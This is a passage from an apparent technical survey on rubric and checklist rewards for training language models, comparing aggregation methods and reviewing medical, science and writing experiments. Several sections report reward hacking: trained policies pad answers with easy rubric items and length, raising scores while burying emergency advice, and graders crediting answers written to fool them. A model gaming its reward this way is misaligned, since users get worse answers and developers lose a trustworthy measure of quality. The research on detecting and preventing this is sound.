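Mu and colleagues could reuse 21 propositions across prompts because most good refusals look alike. A question about a drug dose or a chemical reaction needs its own criteria, since an answer can be clear, polite and well organized but still recommend the wrong dose. Researchers therefore have a language model write a separate checklist for each prompt. Policies trained on these checklists have usually done better than policies trained on an overall score from the same grader without a checklist. It is less clear whether the grader should mark the items one by one.

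### A rubric for every question

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built two data sets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science. A language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) used each question and its reference answer to write a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. It labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, where a pitfall is a common mistake to avoid.

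One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows a shortened rubric for this question and two invented answers. Answer A does the arithmetic correctly and recommends the full 780. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but does not show its calculations.

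| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | yes | no |
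| Interprets the base deficit (a measure of acidity) | Optional | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of rapid correction | Pitfall | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Share of the total weight | | | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader checks one criterion at a time, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns, $\sum_j w_j z_j / \sum_j w_j$, the same rule that Xie and colleagues use. The researchers set the weights by hand, one for each category. In implicit aggregation, the grader $f$ reads the whole rubric, with the criteria $d_1, \dots, d_k$ and their categories, and gives answer $y$ to question $x$ a single rating:

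$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = f\big(x, y, \{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\big)$$

The rating runs from 1 to 10 and is rescaled to between 0 and 1. Explicit aggregation scores A slightly higher than B, although A's advice is riskier. With implicit aggregation, the grader reads the list of criteria and gives a holistic label. It can treat a wrong dose as outweighing everything else, but a developer can't see how it weighed the criteria.

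For comparison, the researchers had the same grader rate answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, once with the reference answer and once without it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on each reward for 300 steps. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and the training algorithm, GRPO, favoured answers that scored above the average of the 16.

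### The overall score won when the grader had a checklist

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring rubrics by physicians, the policy trained with it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the policy trained on ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of expert-level science, the relative gain was 7%. It did only slightly better than ratings that used the reference answer.

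Implicit aggregation also beat explicit aggregation, but Gunjal and colleagues show that gap only in a chart, without stating a number. They describe hand-set weights as easier to interpret and control but brittle. Using the same four generic criteria for every question, such as "concise" and "free of factual errors", did worse than using rubrics for individual questions.

HealthBench particularly favors the rubric-trained policies because it also uses rubrics for scoring, and GPT-4o-mini did the grading in both training and testing. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice test, which is more independent of the training method.

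Another experiment compared more kinds of training signal on HealthBench, using about 3,500 of its prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. All the rubric rewards in this table used implicit aggregation.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
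| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on the reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the plain rating by 12.0 points, but 7.8 of those came from showing the grader the reference answer. Turning that answer into a rubric added the other 4.2. A rubric added 8.1 points among the signals that didn't use a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat the rating with a reference answer by only 0.3 points, though they describe it as significantly better. What appears to be the same setup scored 35.9% in this experiment and 37.2% in another, so gaps of about a point are too small to rank two methods. Model-written rubrics therefore did about as well as the physicians'.

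The exact weights seem to matter little when the grader weighs the criteria itself. Removing the category labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

The researchers also conclude that rubrics help small graders most. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, adding the rubric raised the policy's score on a set of medical questions from 22.0% to 26.7%. The pattern is uneven, though, since the score barely moved with a 14-billion-parameter grader, from 24.9% to 25.0%, but rose from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini.

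### Checklists against preference reward models

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with ratings from the same grader, but not with the most common holistic signal, a reward model trained on preferences. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They call their method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback.

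For each checklist, small models first answered the prompt with varying quality. The larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then listed all the ways an answer could fail and rated the importance of each item from 0 to 100. This process produced checklists for 130,000 prompts from WildChat. Every checklist also included an item requiring a direct answer in a suitable tone, because early policies had learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

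The same large model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 of these scores. For items that a program could check, such as whether a word appears, they also included the program's result in the average. The answer's overall score was the weighted average of its item scores.

The researchers then turned the scores into preferences. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each prompt, and direct preference optimization trained it to favour the one with the higher score, using only the 40% of pairs where the answers differed most. The baselines followed almost the same procedure with different scorers, so they differed little except in the source of the labels. One baseline used Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model that ranked fourth on RewardBench at the time, and another used ArmoRM, a smaller reward model. In a third, the 72-billion-parameter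 grader gave one overall score without a checklist.

The first three tests in the table check whether answers follow explicit instructions. The other two, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, use open-ended requests. The Arena-Hard scores here are corrected for style, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
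| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Grader, overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Grader, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist was the only source of labels that improved the policy on all five tests. It did best on the three tests of explicit instructions, but Skywork did best on both open-ended tests, so the paper's title is true of only some of its results. Tests that count satisfied instructions resemble a checklist, and tests based on which answer a judge prefers resemble the labels used to train a preference reward model, so each signal did best on the tests most like it.

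The last two rows show most clearly what a checklist adds, because both use the same grader. The policy trained on checklists scored 3.4 to 8.0 points higher on every test, and the one trained on an overall score did worse than the starting model on four of the five. Part of the gap comes from the verification programs. Without them, the checklist policy scored 73.8 on FollowBench, and its lead there fell from 5.0 points to 3.5.

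One example suggests why the policy learned so little from the overall score. Asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, the policy produced one good translation and one that broke down into fragments of several languages. The grader gave both answers 100 without a checklist, but 95.2 and 0 with one. The programs also gave both answers 100, so they would have missed the failure on their own.

Checklist quality also mattered. When the large model wrote checklists from the prompt alone, without seeing flawed answers, the trained policy scored 76.9 on IFEval, slightly below the starting model. Grading every item took about four days on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut that time by more than half and kept much of the benefit.

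Checklist scores are worse than the reward models at predicting people's preferences. They picked the preferred answer 80.7% of the time on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category and 71.4% on safety, compared with 89.9% and 93.0% for Skywork. But training on checklist scores produced the model that followed instructions better. HelpSteer3 showed a similar mismatch between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trained.

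Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, replaced a conventional reward model with a rubric grader and kept the policy and training data fixed. Their 235-billion-parameter grader compares two answers, notes how they differ, and writes criteria for that pair. It scores each criterion from −2 to 2, and a formula outside the grader combines the scores. Averaged over five benchmarks, the rubric policy scored 71.3 and the reward-model policy 68.4. Most of the gain came from JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On EQ-Bench, the rubric policy scored a point lower. When the grader scored answers singly instead of in pairs, the average was 69.4.

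The large grader may explain some of that gain, so their comparison of two 8-billion-parameter judges is useful. One was an unmodified grader, and the other was a reward model that started from the same model and was trained on 26 million preference pairs. The grader agreed with the correct preferences more often on RM-Bench (92.4% against 82.6%) and JudgeBench (89.5% against 73.4%), but less often on the other two benchmarks.

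### How an overall verdict dilutes each criterion

Implicit aggregation beat explicit aggregation in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, nevertheless argue for judging one criterion at a time. Suppose that a grader compares two answers, and let $\Delta_m$ be the gap in their quality on criterion $m$, such as originality. If the grader judges only that criterion, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that it picks the better answer:

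$$p_{\text{single}} = \sigma(\gamma\,\Delta_m)$$

The number $\gamma$ is the grader's sharpness, or how reliably it notices a gap of a given size. In an overall comparison, the grader weighs all the criteria together. If criterion $m$ has weight $\alpha_m$ and the weights add up to 1, the probability becomes

$$p_{\text{overall}} = \sigma\big(\gamma(\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m)\big), \qquad Z_m = \sum_{\ell \neq m} \alpha_\ell \Delta_\ell$$

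where $Z_m$ is the combined effect of all the other criteria. Take a gap of 1 and a sharpness of 2. The more original answer wins 88% of comparisons on originality alone. If originality has a weight of 0.2 and the answers are otherwise equal, that answer wins only 60% of overall comparisons. If the other criteria favour its rival by a combined 0.3, it wins 45%, so the overall label points against the more original answer more often than for it.

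The researchers measure the loss with Fisher information, which expresses how much a single label narrows down the size of the gap:

$$\frac{I_{\text{overall}}}{I_{\text{single}}} = \alpha_m^2\, \frac{p_{\text{overall}}(1-p_{\text{overall}})}{p_{\text{single}}(1-p_{\text{single}})}$$

In the 88% and 60% example the ratio is about 0.09, so it takes roughly 11 overall labels to learn as much about originality as from one originality label. When both comparisons are close to even, the ratio is $\alpha_m^2$, and it takes 25. The actual number is higher in both cases, because the formula assumes $Z_m$ is known, but a learner observes only which answer won.

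If every criterion needs a label, five equally weighted criteria take five judgments, so the advantage per judgment on any one criterion falls from 25 to 5.

Single-criterion labels have no advantage for estimating total quality. When comparisons are close to even, a single-criterion label estimates the gap on its criterion with a variance of $4/\gamma^2$, and an overall label estimates the total gap with the same variance. Averaging the five single-criterion estimates gives an estimate of the total with a variance of $4/(5\gamma^2)$, the same as five overall labels. Unequal weights or lopsided comparisons make the single-criterion labels less efficient. Du and colleagues found a similar result for numerical labels on parts of an episode.

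The argument therefore strongly supports using single-criterion labels to control one chosen quality, but it supports using them to improve answers overall only if the grader judges narrow questions more accurately than broad ones.

### Is the grader equally sharp on both tasks?

Motwani and colleagues assume the same $\gamma$ in both formulas and don't measure it in either task. For learning about one criterion, this assumption can be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. In the originality example, the grader's sharpness on originality would have to fall from 2 to 0.4 before its single-criterion comparisons were as uninformative as its overall ones. For learning about total quality, any difference in sharpness determines which kind of label is better.

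Some evidence suggests that LLM graders do better with narrow questions. Mu and colleagues noticed this before breaking their refusal guidelines into propositions. Like human examiners, LLM graders are prone to the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, reports that asking for each score in a separate call halved the effect, though it labels the finding exploratory. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the halo effect as its reason for judging criteria separately in its main runs.

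Language models score answers much more consistently on some criteria than on others. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates this consistency on a scale where 0.7 is the usual minimum for acceptability. On HelpSteer2, the models reached 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity but only 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. Helpfulness is a holistic label in that dataset, so the models were more consistent on the broad question than on at least one narrow one.

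The audit by Xie and colleagues provides similar evidence. When their human checks disagreed with GPT-4o's criterion labels, it was mostly about soft qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity. They also tested Qwen3-4B, the model that Motwani and colleagues used as their main grader. When asked to write a yes or no for each criterion in science rubrics, it scored 0.496 against GPT-4o's labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. A simple classifier that read the same model's internal activations scored 0.851, so much of the information was present in the model but missing from its written verdicts. Motwani and colleagues used the model to compare two answers instead of judging one, which may be easier.

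These findings could also explain why implicit aggregation outperformed explicit aggregation for Gunjal and colleagues. Their explicit version asked for a yes or no on every criterion and added up the answers with fixed weights, so each misjudged soft criterion directly affected the reward. Their tests also measured overall quality, for which, under the dilution argument, single-criterion labels have no advantage.

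### Training on one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues tested their approach mainly on short stories. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on each criterion was the share of comparisons it won.

Training began with a single criterion, whether the story fits the prompt, and added another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion always had half the total weight, and the older ones shared the rest. The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained policies on one criterion for 200 steps, the stories kept improving on that criterion but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

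The table compares the full method with versions that lack one or both of its parts. FictionBench measures how often the policy's stories beat the starting model's, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Creative Writing Bench gives an Elo rating based on comparisons between models, with the starting model set at 1,000. LechMazur scores stories on 18 criteria, and the starting model scored 77.0.

| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing Bench | LechMazur |
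|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, one score per story | 57.5% | 1210 | 80.3 |
| Whole rubric, stories compared in pairs | 69.6% | 1195 | 82.0 |
| Criteria added gradually, one score per story | 55.7% | 1357 | 79.6 |
| Criteria added gradually, stories compared in pairs | 73.9% | 1577 | 80.9 |

On FictionBench, switching from scores to comparisons under the whole rubric added 12.1 points, and introducing the criteria gradually added only 4.3 more. Each run covers 40 pairs of stories, so 4.3 points is less than two pairs. When the researchers put the criteria in three random orders, the results ranged from 73.9% to 81.0%, a wider spread than the 4.3-point gain. The whole-rubric comparisons won on LechMazur. The Elo ratings favour the gradual method much more clearly, and all three random orders scored above 1,400.

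Even that result doesn't isolate the effect of narrow judgments, because the full method changes both what the grader judges and when each criterion enters training. No run appears to have the grader judge all 13 criteria separately from the start. The method also needs far more grading. Each prompt has eight stories, which make 28 pairs, so it needs 364 comparisons once all 13 criteria are active. Giving each story one overall score takes eight judgments.

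The policy trained on whole-rubric scores had a problem that the gradual method avoided: its reward kept rising during training while its win rate stopped improving. That policy's stories repeated phrases more often than the starting model's, and some contained stray non-English text, while the gradual method's stories repeated phrases less than the starting model's. Motwani and colleagues credit both the changing criteria, which give the policy less time to exploit any one of them, and the comparison-based rewards, which always average one half within a group, so the policy can't raise them all at once.

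Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and they preferred stories from the model trained with the gradual method to stories from the starting model 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2, not the annotators, compared the gradual method with training on whole-rubric scores, and it chose the gradual method's stories in 71.4% of comparisons.

The researchers also used 13 general criteria to train a policy for HealthBench. The table shows the policy's improvement over the starting model on the full benchmark and on a subset whose criteria several physicians had confirmed.

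| Reward | Full HealthBench | Confirmed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, one score per answer | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Rubric for each prompt | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, one score per answer | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Criteria added gradually, answers compared in pairs | +14.6% | +25.4% |

On the full benchmark, a fixed list did as well as rubrics written for each prompt, and on the subset it did far better. Gunjal and colleagues' result with generic criteria seems to conflict with this, but they used only four, while Motwani and colleagues drew their 13 partly from HealthBench's rubrics. A fixed list can evidently work when its author knows how the test is scored.

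Comparing answers in pairs added only about one percentage point on the full benchmark, but 18 points for fiction. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a grader can tell from one answer alone whether it lists a treatment's side effects, but can recognize a clear plot more easily by comparing answers.

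## What goes wrong when criterion scores are added up

In the sodium bicarbonate example, the answer with the riskier dose scored slightly higher because it earned points on other criteria. A weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others, which researchers call compensation. A policy can learn to exploit this, so that its rubric scores rise while its answers get worse.

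### Trading an essential criterion for easy ones

Suppose a rubric for a medical question has one essential criterion with a weight of 5, such as telling the patient to go to an emergency room, and four easy criteria with a weight of 2 each, such as reminding the patient to drink water.

| Answer | Essential criterion (5) | Easy criteria met (2 each) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 4 of 4 | 8/13 = 0.62 |
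| B | yes | 1 of 4 | 7/13 = 0.54 |

Answer A wins although it leaves out the one thing the patient needs to know. Raising the essential criterion's weight to 7 would put B ahead, 9/15 to 8/15, but two more easy criteria in the rubric would let A overtake it again. To ensure that easy criteria can never make up for missing the essential one, its weight must exceed the combined weight of all the others.

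*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that training makes this problem worse. A small model can't reliably make the right triage decision, but it can easily add a reminder about fluids. The weighted sum gives both the same reward per unit of weight, so the policy gains most by meeting the easy criteria.

### Higher scores, worse answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical questions, most with 20 to 30 criteria each. A grader checked every criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum. They then scored the policy on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses the detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

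Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In an 8-billion-parameter version, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller policy's answers also became about four times as long. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever," it wrote 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures. It matches physicians' judgments on these criteria almost as well as physicians match each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared answers without seeing any rubric. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. But appropriateness fell by only 8 points when the judge was a model from the same family as the training grader, so a developer who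 evaluates a policy with such a judge could miss most of the problem.

### Criteria that must hold together

The proposed fix, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria. If $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

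where $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\tilde{w}_k$ is the total weight of the group.

In the worked example, suppose the essential criterion is grouped with the easy one that B meets, for a combined weight of 7, and the other three easy criteria form a group with a weight of 6. B still scores 7/13, but A falls to 6/13. Grouping also changes the policy's incentives. Under the weighted sum, a policy that meets an easy criterion 10 percentage points more often gains 0.015 in expected reward. If that criterion is grouped with the essential one, which the policy meets only 10% of the time, the gain is 0.005.

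ProRubric also rewrites each group of criteria as a short description that ends with a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group. One training question came from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups, and the group on emergencies fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

To see what each reward encourages, the researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and recorded how much each reward changed on a 100-point scale.

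| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer scores higher if it drops its key advice and adds a medical term. Grouping the criteria removes most of the reward for the term. But no version of the scoring penalizes the missing advice by much, even though that omission is the reason for grouping.

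Training runs with the same criteria and different rewards gave the following results, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answer limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
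| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

The rewards that worked all had the grader judge several criteria together. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while cutting the length or changing the weights recovered almost nothing. The gain probably didn't come from requiring every criterion to hold, since a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group scored 36.3. A single rating from a grader that read the whole checklist also did as well as ProRubric, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that implicit aggregation beats explicit aggregation.

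The last row complicates the paper's argument that the combining rule is the main cause. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered nearly as much as grouping did. That criterion carries between a sixth and a third of the total weight and covers almost the same things as the physician criteria. Still, the result supports an explanation that the paper attributes to Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who saw the same reversal and blamed rubrics that omit important failures. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, so the combining rule and the omissions both seem to matter.

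None of the rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Group scores are still added together, so an answer that fails one group can make up for it with points from the others. In the car accident rubric, the emergency group accounts for 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails only that group scores 0.75.

### Medicine suffered most, and writing improved

The researchers repeated the comparison in other fields, scoring 200 answers per field on four general criteria, such as avoiding repetition and putting the main request first.

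| Field | Starting model | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Medical rubrics contain many criteria that an answer can meet just by mentioning something. Science criteria require work such as deriving a threshold energy, and just naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edited answers. The science policies' answers got longer by adding correct material that nobody had asked for. Whether this made the answers worse depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's science answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna mostly preferred the untrained model's.

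The researchers can't explain why writing improved. Letting high scores on some criteria make up for low scores on others is also harmless when the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests how much of a research topic an answer covers, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

A weighted sum can also misrank answers when every criterion matters equally, because graders separate good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan and colleagues study graders that score a criterion by the log of the probability of "yes" minus the log of the probability of "no." They measure how sharply the grader separates answers on criterion $k$ by its reward gain,

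$$\Delta_k = \bar{D}_k^{\text{met}} - \bar{D}_k^{\text{unmet}}$$

where the first term is the grader's average score on answers that really meet the criterion and the second is its average score on answers that don't. A criterion with weight $w_k$ then affects the total in proportion to $w_k \Delta_k$.

Suppose that three criteria have equal weights, but meeting them adds 20, 4 and 4 points to an answer's score. An answer that meets only the first criterion gets 20 points and ranks above an answer that meets the other two, which gets 8. On one data set, the gain from meeting a criterion averaged 22 points for a Mistral-7B grader, with a standard deviation of about 9. The grader ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the difference in gains favoured the better answer, and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

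Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies the grader's random errors on that criterion.

Clipping worked better. For each group of answers, the method finds the centre of the low scores and the centre of the high scores, then moves any score outside the range between them to the nearest end, so that no single extreme score can dominate. Clipping raised the share of groups ranked correctly to 77.2%, but replacing Mistral-7B with a 27-billion-parameter grader raised it to 84.9% without any clipping.

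Clipping doesn't address compensation. The correct ranking in these experiments depends only on how many criteria an answer meets, so an answer that meets four easy criteria is supposed to rank above one that meets only the essential criterion.

### When graders disagree

Adding up scores from several graders raises a similar problem. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues first measured how much the choice of grader matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same medical rubrics with five different graders, each of which gave one rating for the whole rubric. The policies scored from 0.296 to 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the best and worst grader was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one.

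Averaging two graders didn't help. Policies trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 separately scored 0.296 and 0.338, and a policy trained on their average scored 0.307. The researchers then made two changes:

- They weighted each grader by its confidence, $1/(1+\text{variance})$, where the variance comes from the probabilities that the grader gives to the ratings 1 to 5. If one grader is certain of a 4 and another is split evenly between 2 and 4, the second counts half as much and the combined rating is 3.67 instead of 3.5.
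- They ignored answers on which the graders' ratings differed by more than 1.2 points. Such an answer gets the average reward of its group, so it has no effect on the policy.

Ignoring disputed answers, only about 5% of the total, raised the Gemini and DeepSeek pair's score from 0.307 to 0.347. Using both changes with a different pair gave the best score, 0.364. On GPQA-Diamond, the gain over the best single grader was not statistically significant.

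The medical gains are less certain than they look. In a smaller test, a threshold that removed 2% of answers gave a worse policy than removing none (0.273 against 0.314), while one that removed 5% gave a better policy (0.330). This inconsistency suggests that much of the difference comes from chance variation between training runs, which the reported confidence intervals for HealthBench don't reflect because they cover only the choice of test questions. The researchers acknowledge that dropping disputed answers also carries a safety risk, because one grader may have correctly spotted a danger that the other missed.

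The graders rated whole answers, so the experiment doesn't show which criteria they disagreed about. If they had judged each criterion separately, a developer could drop only the disputed ones.

### Does the combining rule matter for fixed answers?

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found that how the scores were combined made little difference. They kept the criteria and the grader's verdicts fixed and compared four ways of computing the total: a flat list or a tree of criteria, each with two ways of setting the weights. Depending on the method, the totals correctly predicted 72.2% to 73.2% of preferences with one grader and 71.3% to 73.3% with another.

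One possible explanation is that they scored fixed answers, while the ProRubric experiments trained a policy, which can learn to exploit a grader's errors. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, looked for such errors in a grader for questions about images. The grader normally extracts a value from the answer and a program checks it. Without the program, accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed (95.3% against 95.0%), but the grader wrongly gave credit to 21.2% of answers written to fool it, up from 18.0%. Testing only ordinary answers would have missed this weakness.

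Fan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. With their stronger grader, adding raw scores and adding probabilities ranked fixed answers almost equally well. But Mistral-7B scored 45.8 on WritingBench after training on summed raw scores, 48.5 after training on summed probabilities, and 52.2 after training on clipped scores. Clipping had improved the ranking of fixed answers by only 0.5 points on one data set and 5.1 on the other.

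The ProRubric experiments also include a policy trained only to imitate answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness was 66.3, above the untrained model, and its HealthBench coverage matched ProRubric's. Choosing finished answers by rubric score did no visible damage on these measures, unlike training against a rubric score. The six candidates may have come from a stronger model, so this isn't a clean comparison. The imitating policy also lost accuracy outside medicine, including 12 points on GPQA-Diamond at the 8-billion-parameter size.

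But the disagreement also has a simpler explanation. All four of Qian and colleagues' rules are weighted averages, and none requires several criteria to be met at once. When the ProRubric researchers changed only the weights in the sum, the trained policy barely changed. Both results therefore show that reweighting a sum does little. Qian and colleagues didn't test grouping criteria, which is the change that helped in training. Scoring their fixed answers with grouped criteria would show how much of the difference comes from training itself.

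Requiring every criterion in a group to hold makes the score more sensitive to grading errors than a sum is. If a grader judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all eight criteria in a group right only 66% of the time, and one mistake can void the group. ProRubric reduces this risk by having the grader give one verdict per group. Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule, which sets the whole reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion. Under this rule, A in the worked example would score 0 and B would keep its 7/13. Yu and colleagues' method beat training on checked final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 image benchmarks, but they didn't test the rule separately from their other changes.

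### Over-optimization of rubrics and preference rewards

Over-optimization means that a policy keeps raising its reward after its answers have stopped improving. Fan and colleagues describe rubric rewards as less prone to this than preference reward models, but they cite earlier work for the claim and don't test it.

In the comparisons by Viswanathan and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues, the policy trained on criteria did better on average than the one trained on a preference reward model. Both report scores for finished policies, so they don't show whether either policy's quality had peaked earlier in training. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained on a fixed set of answer pairs, which gives a policy little chance to find weaknesses in the reward.

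Both kinds of reward can fail this way. DeepSeek kept its training on preference rewards short to avoid the problem, and Motwani and colleagues saw it with a whole-rubric score. Preference reward models are well known to encourage overly long answers, and rubrics can too. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained with one grader, the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% to 97%. With a different grader, they tried an explicit length penalty, which brought answers back to about their original length without lowering the score.

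Appropriateness for the medical policy trained on a weighted sum had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50, the first checkpoint, so stopping early would not have helped. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model kept appropriateness at 49.3, but the policy then learned very little, with coverage rising by less than two points.

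## Learning the criteria from preference labels

In most of the experiments so far, researchers, experts or a large language model had to supply the criteria. Preferences are easier to get, and developers already have large collections of them. In 2026, several groups tried to infer the criteria behind these preferences, so that nobody would have to write or label criteria. The judges they trained became more accurate, but an accurate judge can still rely on criteria that did not influence the rater's choice.

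### Self-written criteria can mislead a judge

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, first tried the approach that needed the fewest resources, in which a model writes its own criteria. They began with reasoning reward models, which are language models that read a prompt and two answers, write out their reasoning and name the better answer. They trained two of these, starting from the 8-billion-parameter models Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 preference pairs, rewarding each correct verdict. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a data set in which AI models, not people, judged the answers.

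The test used the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. For each pair, the untrained base model wrote a rubric of yes-or-no questions. In most cases, the rubric barely changed the probability that the judge gave to the better answer. When the Tulu3 judge showed larger changes, that probability fell much more often than it rose.

These small averages combined large positive and large negative effects. The researchers had the base model write five rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated every rubric from 1 to 5. They then tested the judges on 300 pairs that had both a good rubric (4 or 5) and a bad one (1 or 2).

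| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one, so the rating method itself accounts for some of this gap. But the judges clearly followed the rubrics, and bad rubrics hurt about as much as good ones helped.

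### Sorting rubrics by their effect on the verdict

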